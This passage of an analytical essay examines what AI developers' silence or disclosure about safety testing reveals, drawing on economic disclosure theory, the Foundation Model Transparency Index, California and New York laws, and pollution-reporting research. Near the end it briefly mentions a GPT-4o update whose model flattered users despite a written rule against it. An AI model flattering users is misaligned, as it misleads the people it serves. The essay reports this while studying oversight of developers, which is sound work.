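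In all three cases, the developer eventually disclosed some testing, so the lack of a report at launch didn't prove that it had done none. But each developer also had something unflattering to disclose: late access for the British institute, a model that was only moderately safe on its own, and scores above a draft threshold. These cases can't show how often companies that publish no report at launch have tested their models, because a company that never ran any tests would have had nothing to publish later.

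### Why economists treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who says nothing about quality. Suppose that developers' safety practice is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If the public assumes that silent developers score an average of 50, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Those still silent then average 25, so every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developers are silent, and the public is right to infer that their safety practice is poor.

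The conclusion changes if publishing is costly. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points of reputation. Developers who score below 20 will then do better by staying silent, and their average score will be 10. If the cost is 40 points, everyone below 80 will stay silent and their average will be 40, not much lower than the average of 50 for all developers.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails if some sellers have nothing to disclose and buyers can't tell which ones. If a quarter of developers have no evidence of their own score, developers that know they scored below about 33 can stay silent and be mistaken for them, even when publishing is free. Silent developers will then average about 33, which is below the overall average but far from the worst.

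Dye's point is a good defence of silence about some subjects. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy it used, and that has nothing to do with how careful it is. The point is a much weaker defence of silence about dangerous capability evaluations. A developer of a leading model that has no results to publish has usually chosen not to run the tests, which reflects badly on its safety practice. The developer of a small, weak model could reasonably make the same choice.

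Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that sellers can't lie, but outsiders can rarely verify a safety report. If a careless developer can publish an impressive report as easily as a careful one can, whether a developer publishes is weaker evidence of how careful it is. Their argument also depends on the public noticing who is silent. Most people who use a chatbot never look for its safety report, so a company loses few of them by not publishing one.

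A test result can also be both good and bad news for a company. If a company's tests show that its model could help someone build a weapon, publishing the results would reveal both careful testing and a dangerous product, so the company might keep them private.

### How much silence should change an outsider's mind

Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones publish a full safety report. Out of 100 developers, 10 careful ones and 30 careless ones would then publish no such report. Knowing that a developer is among these 40 lowers the chance that it is careful from 50% to 25%.

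Now suppose that publishing has drawbacks for careful developers too, perhaps because their tests produce more details that an attacker could use, and only half of them publish. The silent developers then include 25 careful and 30 careless ones, so a silent developer has a 45% chance of being careful, and an outsider would learn very little from its silence.

The table compares these cases with three others. All the numbers are invented, and half of the developers are careful in every row.

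| Careful developers that publish | Careless developers that publish | Chance that a silent developer is careful | Chance that a publishing developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 2% | 71% |
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 56% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 83% |
| 30% | 40% | 54% | 43% |

The top row is close to the case Grossman and Milgrom described, in which almost every careful developer publishes and silence is strong evidence of carelessness. In the fourth row, publishing is burdensome for everyone and 70% of developers are silent, yet silence is still some evidence of carelessness. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often careless developers are silent than careful ones, not on how common silence is.

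In the bottom row, careful developers publish less often than careless ones, so silence is a slightly good sign. This seems unlikely for whole safety reports, but it could be true of a narrow subject such as how a company protects its servers. An outsider should therefore judge silence separately for each subject. Hiding a network design should not count against a company, but security does not justify failing to state whether it tested its model at all.

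The result also depends on the share of developers assumed to be careful. If only 20% are careful, and the publication rates are still 80% for careful developers and 40% for the others, a silent developer has about an 8% chance of being careful.

Independent evidence can outweigh silence. Suppose that 70% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones have models that withstand a standard set of attacks, whether or not they publish. In the original example, a silent developer has a 25% chance of being careful. That chance rises to about 54% if its model withstands the attacks and falls to about 11% if it doesn't.

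### How strong the case is for careful but silent developers

There is good evidence that developers do some safety work they publish late or never, but most of that evidence comes from companies that already publish a fair amount. Google's delay in publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report shows that a missing report can be a poor guide to the safety work done on one model, but not that a company can publish almost nothing about safety for years and still be careful.

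Z.ai may be the best candidate for a company that is more careful than its documents suggest. It has no published safety framework, but FLI credits it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting threats from its own use of its models. Alibaba also has no published framework, but it has one team working on model safety and another on security. These are signs of real effort, but they fall far short of showing that either company tests its models as thoroughly as Anthropic or OpenAI does.

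A careful company that publishes nothing will inevitably leave outsiders little evidence of its care, but a few of its practices should still be visible. For example, attackers would notice if its models had unusually strong safeguards. FAR.AI tested four developers and found the weakest safeguards at xAI, which had also disclosed the least about safety of the four. This was only one test, and it left out most of the companies that disclose little.

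The argument that a silent developer may still be careful is therefore weakest for safeguards against misuse, which outsiders can test, and strongest for server security and internal monitoring, where companies have good reasons for secrecy and outsiders can see very little. Even there, a company can let a government institute or an independent auditor check its work, much as Reed and colleagues suggest for sensitive test details. If it publishes nothing and lets nobody look, security hardly justifies its silence, and outsiders should assume that it is probably less careful than its more open competitors until they have better evidence.

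## What happens when disclosure is scored or required

When a developer is free to decide what to publish, its choice is evidence about the developer. Once an index scores disclosure or a law penalizes silence, the same document may be evidence only that the company wanted to earn points or avoid a fine.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

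### How a reward weakens a measure

Suppose a transparency score depends on a company's safety practice, which varies among companies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and on unrelated factors such as how cautious its lawyers are, which add variation with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the score and practice is then about 0.89. If customers start choosing suppliers by their scores, some companies may hire people to raise theirs while others don't. Suppose this adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 15. Even if no company lies or lets its safety practice get worse, the correlation falls to about 0.53.

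A disclosure index becomes a worse guide to which companies are safest when some of them put more effort than others into raising their scores. If every company raised its score by the same 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, at least until the top companies reached the maximum. Scoring might also improve practice, for example if a company runs a test because the index has an item for it, so an index can make companies safer even as its ranking becomes less accurate.

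Companies whose safety reports are scored or required could respond by filling in the easiest items, making the reports longer, choosing tests that favour them, or weakening enforceable commitments. The evidence that AI developers do these things is much stronger for some than for others.

The best-documented response to scored or required disclosure is to fill in the easy items. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their risks and safeguards without publishing any results. The table gives the number of companies, out of 13.

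| Subject | List or describe it | Publish results | Let outsiders reproduce the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards added in training | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Capabilities are the exception because good results help to sell the model. Companies can list risks and safeguards quickly, but reporting results for them requires running tests, and the results may be embarrassing. The index didn't necessarily cause this pattern, since companies would have the same reasons to prefer lists if nobody scored them.

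There is also evidence that disclosures have grown longer, but mostly in the answers companies send to the index. Wan and colleagues found that these answers had become wordier since 2023, which they attributed largely to their own more specific instructions. In 2025 they also gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, copied the samples' format. IBM may simply have been following instructions. Safety reports haven't grown steadily, since Anthropic's got shorter between June and September 2026.

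The clearest case of choosing favourable results concerns capabilities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. A developer could do the same with safety tests. Some have made choices that flattered their models, such as leaving out experts' scores. Outsiders don't know why they made those choices, so deliberate selection is only suspected.

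There is also evidence that companies have softened their commitments, most clearly their pause pledges. The claim that they did so because somebody might enforce the commitments is only a suspicion.

### How effort raises a transparency score

The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 FMTI average 54 points. The six whose reports the FMTI team compiled average 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies can reveal facts that outsiders cannot find. On 59% of the indicators about how a company built its model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its use.

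Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To examine this, the researchers picked six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others earned 3.5. Writing a report should make little difference on these indicators, so the gap suggests that the two groups differ in openness. But the gap is wider overall, where companies that didn't write reports earned only 46% as many points as those that did, compared with 76% on these six. Writing a report and being more open probably both raise scores, though six indicators are too few to say how much each contributes.

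Companies could improve their scores again after seeing the first results. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and DeepSeek were the only two of the six companies without written reports to take part in this stage, and they finished with the highest scores of the six.

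These gains came in a few weeks in August and September 2025, for models that the companies had chosen by May, so they can't reflect much improvement in safety practice. They do reflect some improvement in transparency, because the new information is public. For example, an earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, partly because some disclosed more in response to the index. These disclosures don't show that the companies' security improved.

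Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have middling scores. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, a score of 40 reflects what a company considers respectable more than how open it could be.

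This is plausible but hard to confirm. The five companies might have similar scores because they share the same reasons for secrecy about data and computing power. They also reach those scores in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matches each of the other four on fewer than 70. Meta's score also fell by nearly half in a year, which would be surprising if the company were trying to avoid a low score.

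### Laws on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

The law could make reports more accurate because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is following its framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Employees who draft reassuring statements now have to consider that the attorney general might later compare those statements with the test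 results.

The law could also encourage vague wording, because it lets each company decide what its framework promises. A company that promised to withhold any model scoring above 30% on a certain test would clearly break the law by releasing one, while a company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would be very unlikely to break it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies covered, since they all earn more than $500 million. Lawyers may worry more about the publicity from a violation, but vague wording protects against that too.

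New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has requirements broadly similar to California's, but it generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. A company will probably write one report to satisfy both states, so it may be hard to tell the effects of the two laws apart.

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but the public may see only a summary. A company can safely give a regulator details that would help an attacker if published, and the regulator can ask questions about them. The Code could therefore leave regulators better informed while public reports stay the same. Wan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires little public transparency from these companies, and that the Code only encourages them to consider publishing more.

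Companies that have signed at least part of the Code average 11.2 points more on FMTI than the others, but the gap falls to about 4 points without IBM. The Code came out midway through the scoring, so it can't explain much of either gap. But Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, found one sign of its influence. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk the Code names. Google may have started to take manipulation more seriously, or it may have just copied the category from the Code.

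*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish more, and lawmakers would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators and set up a system for reporting harm after release. SB 53 includes whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Its effect on accuracy may therefore depend on whether employees notice errors in a report and are willing to point them out.

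### What changed in 2026

Some developments in 2026 are consistent with the laws having an effect, but each has other possible explanations.

Eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law might have prompted this by letting the state enforce companies' promises, but Anthropic cited competition. Companies were also weakening their documents before the law applied. xAI, for example, dropped its draft thresholds a month before the governor signed the bill.

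OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 included preset thresholds and expert comparisons of the kind its 2025 report on o3 had lacked. SB 53 may have helped, but reports were already getting more detailed, and OpenAI had faced public criticism for these omissions.

The most suggestive case involves securities law. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, contrary to its safety report on Mythos 5.2. Companies can face expensive lawsuits for misleading investors, so the people who drafted the filing had good reason to choose the more cautious reading of the threshold. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements already covered the safety report, and Anthropic didn't choose that reading there. A single episode can't show whether liability explains the difference or somebody simply reread the threshold.

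### Pollution reports and pollution

Researchers have studied a similar question for more than 40 years, with far more companies, by asking whether those that write more about the environment pollute less. They can check this in the United States because the government has required many factories since the late 1980s to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Companies supply those figures themselves, but separately from the prose in their annual reports.

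Two of the best-known studies disagree on whether cleaner companies disclose more. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) found that companies with worse toxic releases disclosed more, while *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found that cleaner companies did.

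| | Patten | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 131 American companies, in polluting and other industries | 191 American companies, in the five most polluting industries |
| Documents | Annual reports for 1990 | Environmental reports and websites |
| Measure of performance | Toxic releases in 1988 | Toxic releases relative to sales, and the share of waste treated or recycled |
| Who disclosed more | Worse performers | Better performers |

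The documents may explain much of the difference. An annual report in 1990 could express concern for the environment or describe a new filter without giving any figures. Clarkson and colleagues scored only voluntary disclosures, using a new index based on international reporting guidelines. The index gave 79 of its 95 points for "hard" information, such as measured emissions, that a heavily polluting company would struggle to imitate. The other 16 were for "soft" claims about vision, strategy and initiatives.

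The choice of industries may matter too. Patten's result was stronger outside the polluting industries. He suggested that companies in other industries normally face little political pressure, so a bad record brings them more of it and they write more in response. Clarkson's team studied only the polluting industries, where every company was already under pressure.

Each study supports a different theory of why companies disclose. Economists expect good performers to publish more because they want to show their record, while other researchers expect bad performers to do so to defend themselves. Patten had earlier found that oil companies other than Exxon wrote more about the environment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, although the spill had not changed their own environmental performance. Clarkson and colleagues acknowledged that this defensive motive explained some patterns in their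 data.

The difference between hard and soft information doesn't fully explain when disclosure tracks performance. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) describes four studies that can serve as a test. One applied the Clarkson team's method to 324 electricity companies and also found that cleaner companies disclosed more. Another used the same framework with 74 American companies and found the reverse. A study of 198 large American companies found a positive link between environmental performance and disclosures specifically about pollution. But when Clarkson and other co-authors studied 51 Australian companies, the worse performers disclosed more.

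### What the later reviews found

Three reviews have combined the results of many such studies, and they disagree even about whether the relation is positive or negative.

Cho and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.013 between disclosure and performance in 16 studies of 2,672 companies. The significance level they published implies a plausible range of about -0.09 to 0.11. Even at the top of that range, disclosure would account for only about 1% of the differences in performance. Doan and Sassen (2020), in *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, covered 62 studies and found a weak negative link. Ali, Wilson and Saeed (2024), in *A meta-analytical study of cultural conditions moderating the relationship between environmental performance*, covered 43 studies and found a significant positive one.

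The studies varied widely around the average. If the 16 studies had differed only by chance, the usual statistic for disagreement would have been about 15, but it was 84. Cho and colleagues found that the decade of the data explained some of this variation, but country, industry and the way researchers had measured disclosure and performance made no significant difference. Doan and Sassen found that measurement does affect the outcome. They are probably right, because they had 251 separate results and so a better chance of detecting such an effect. Ali's team found that the link between disclosure and performance also varies with national culture and was stronger, for example, in countries that put more weight on the long term.

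A correlation can also miss a relation that isn't a straight line. Two studies, one of 363 American companies and one of 533 Chinese companies, found that both the best and the worst performers disclosed more than those in between. In that case, a reader could infer from a long report that a company was probably not average, but not whether it was good or bad.

This research gives no reason to assume that fuller reports generally come from better companies. If the link were strong in most industries and countries, three reviews would not disagree about its direction. The much more encouraging correlation of 0.79 between FMTI and the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings is based on only eight companies and partly on shared evidence. Pollution researchers had data on hundreds of companies and a separate measure of performance.

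### How companies respond to ratings

Ratings can still change what companies do. In the early 2000s, KLD, which rated companies for socially minded investors, began rating many more companies. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion as a natural experiment. The companies had not asked KLD to rate them, so the ratings were unlikely to result from plans they already had. An earlier version of the paper, *Shamed and able*, studied more than 650 American companies.

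Companies that got poor ratings improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. They improved most where it was cheap to do so. *How firms respond to being rated*, Boston College's summary of the research, adds that companies in highly regulated industries were more likely to improve.

Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley later studied companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and companies it never rated. They tracked the pounds of toxic chemicals each company released per year. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that poorly rated companies tended to cut their releases more than companies with good ratings or none. The researchers also examined whether companies behaved differently when KLD rated more of their competitors, since a rating might affect a whole industry.

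One problem with such findings is that a company with an unusually bad record has more room to improve, and may do so even if no one rates it. Comparing it with unrated companies only partly solves this, because many of them weren't doing badly to begin with.

FMTI scores follow the same pattern. The table gives the six companies that the index has covered in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
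|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | -13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | -23 |

The rank correlation between a company's first score and its later change is -0.94. It would still be about -0.7 if scores in the two years were completely unrelated, because companies that start low have more room to rise than companies that start high. The indicators also changed between the two years. The two lowest-scoring companies may well have responded to embarrassment, but the two highest became more secretive despite being scored.

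More importantly, KLD rated environmental performance, so a company that wanted a better rating had a reason to pollute less, whereas a company can raise its FMTI score by writing more. The Future of Life Institute's safety rating is closer to KLD's, but the institute's reviewers see little that companies don't publish, so the easiest way for a developer to raise its grade might be to improve its documents.

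### Selective disclosure

A company can also disclose a lot and leave out what matters most. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou measured this across 4,750 companies in 45 countries in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016). They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators each company disclosed with the same share weighted by how much damage each impact caused. If a company discloses eight of its ten impacts, but the two it omits cause 70% of the damage, it has disclosed 80% by number and only 30% by damage. The 50-point difference measures how selective its disclosure is.

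The most damaging companies were less selective than others about what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. They may have feared that activists or journalists would catch them hiding something. Such scrutiny works only if outsiders can find out what a company has left out.

Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, also question the idea that poor performers simply publish good news and hide bad news. These companies are under pressure to disclose but don't want to upset investors. Kim and Cheng found support for the view that such companies choose what to disclose according to how much it matters financially. A company that does this could be quite frank about an embarrassing subject if investors don't care about it.

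A rough version of Marquis's measure for AI developers compares their total FMTI scores with their scores on the ten indicators about risks and mitigations. Writer disclosed 72% of all the indicators but only 40% of those ten, a difference of 32 points. OpenAI disclosed 35% of all the indicators and 70% of the ten. Anthropic and Amazon also did better on the ten than overall, and the other ten companies did worse. The results for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the idea that scrutiny limits selective disclosure, since few AI companies attract more scrutiny. But Google and xAI also get plenty of scrutiny, and both did worse on the ten indicators than overall. The comparison also gives the ten indicators equal weight, so a company could earn most of the points while omitting its most worrying result.

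### When paperwork replaces safety work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why organisations have formal policies that barely affect their work. They argued that organisations adopt the structures society expects because this brings in money and support. Following those structures strictly would often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep the two separate and avoid inspecting the work closely. Schools, for example, carefully check that teachers have the right certificates but rarely check what happens in the classroom.

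This decoupling can happen without dishonesty, for example when the people who write a policy believe in it but the people it is meant to govern have never read it. Requiring a policy can make the problem worse, because a regulator can check that a document exists much more easily than it can check that anyone follows it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn that organisations may carry out risk management for its own sake, and describe audits and documentation that focus on models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". "Unvalidated" is fair, because hardly anyone has measured whether this work prevents harm, but "rituals" goes further than the evidence, since some of the work does lead to changes. For example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because of its tests against its written hacking threshold.

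Kroll's team also describes how true evidence can mislead. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it relied on tests of an older model without showing that later changes didn't matter.

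The most detailed account of a safety document that became mere paperwork comes from the British military. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe near one of the tanks. Only a few years earlier, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for it for the Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

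Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would probably have prevented the accident. Those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. It had identified the hazard that probably caused the fire but wrongly rated it as improbable. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

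The Nimrod documents might have scored well for completeness. They were long, they listed the relevant hazard, and an outside organisation had taken part. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to involve the people who operated the aircraft more in writing them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that there were none.

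The Nimrod is a single case that Haddon-Cave examined because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail in this way. It does suggest good questions to ask about an AI safety report, such as how many risks the company left unresolved and whether the outside reviewer read the evidence. The second question is especially useful because a report can truthfully name a reviewer who did very little.

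Clear proof of decoupling at an AI developer would require evidence from inside the company. A 2025 case at OpenAI came close, because the company had a written instruction that its models should not flatter users but no launch test to enforce it. OpenAI promised to add such a test after the GPT-4o update, so this may have been an oversight rather than a lasting gap. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to find out, since they could ask staff what they last did differently because of a policy.

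### Are specific claims better evidence than general ones?

Research on pollution gives some support for trusting specific, checkable claims more than general ones. Clarkson's team found a positive link between environmental performance and disclosure using an index that mostly counted hard information. According to Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a press release about research by several members of the team, companies that disclosed because of bad press tended to offer more soft information, which was difficult to verify, and might not improve their environmental performance.

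But detailed reporting doesn't guarantee good results. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less with environmental law. Perhaps companies in dirtier businesses needed better management systems because they had more pollution to manage, and still polluted more than companies in cleaner businesses.

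The same could be true of AI. The developers with the most dangerous models have the most to test and report, so longer safety reports could easily go with more dangerous models. This wouldn't mean that those developers were careless. To compare how careful developers are, an outsider would have to adjust for the developers' size and how powerful their models are.

Specific claims should also track practice better than vague ones when developers are rewarded for making them. For instance, rewarding developers for the number of test runs they review would at least lead honest ones to review more. Staff might skim each record to get through more of them, so someone would need to check a sample of the reviews.

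Index makers can reduce gaming by changing what they ask, as Wan and colleagues did in 2025. This makes it harder for companies to reuse old answers, but also harder to compare scores across years.

### How far the lessons carry over

Like the polluters in these studies, companies in any industry may write more when they face criticism, prefer claims that nobody can check, and improve first where it is cheap. The effect sizes are much less likely to apply to AI developers, partly because performance is measured so differently.

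Pounds of toxic chemicals are a rough measure of harm, but thousands of sites have reported them for decades under the same rules. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel could study how thousands of organisations responded when the American government added hundreds of chemicals to the list of those that must be reported. AI has only about a dozen leading developers and no equivalent measure. The closest is probably resistance to jailbreaks, which covers only one kind of safeguard. The worst harms that AI safety work aims to prevent are also rare or have never happened, so a careless developer could go years without a visible failure.

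AI models are also replaced faster than factory processes. A factory may run the same process for 20 years, which gives its owners time to respond to a rating and researchers time to see whether pollution falls. FMTI scored Grok 3, but xAI had released Grok 4.1 by the time the results came out. A company that wanted to improve could do so only for a later model, and researchers would then have to work out whether the rating had caused the improvement or the whole industry had changed.

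Regulators could make such comparisons easier by asking every developer for the same few figures, such as how many hours outsiders spent attacking each model and how many of its test environments leaked. They could then check the figures in a random sample of reports against the companies' own records. Developers would know that regulators might catch a false figure, and researchers would for the first time have a measure of practice that didn't depend on how well a company writes.
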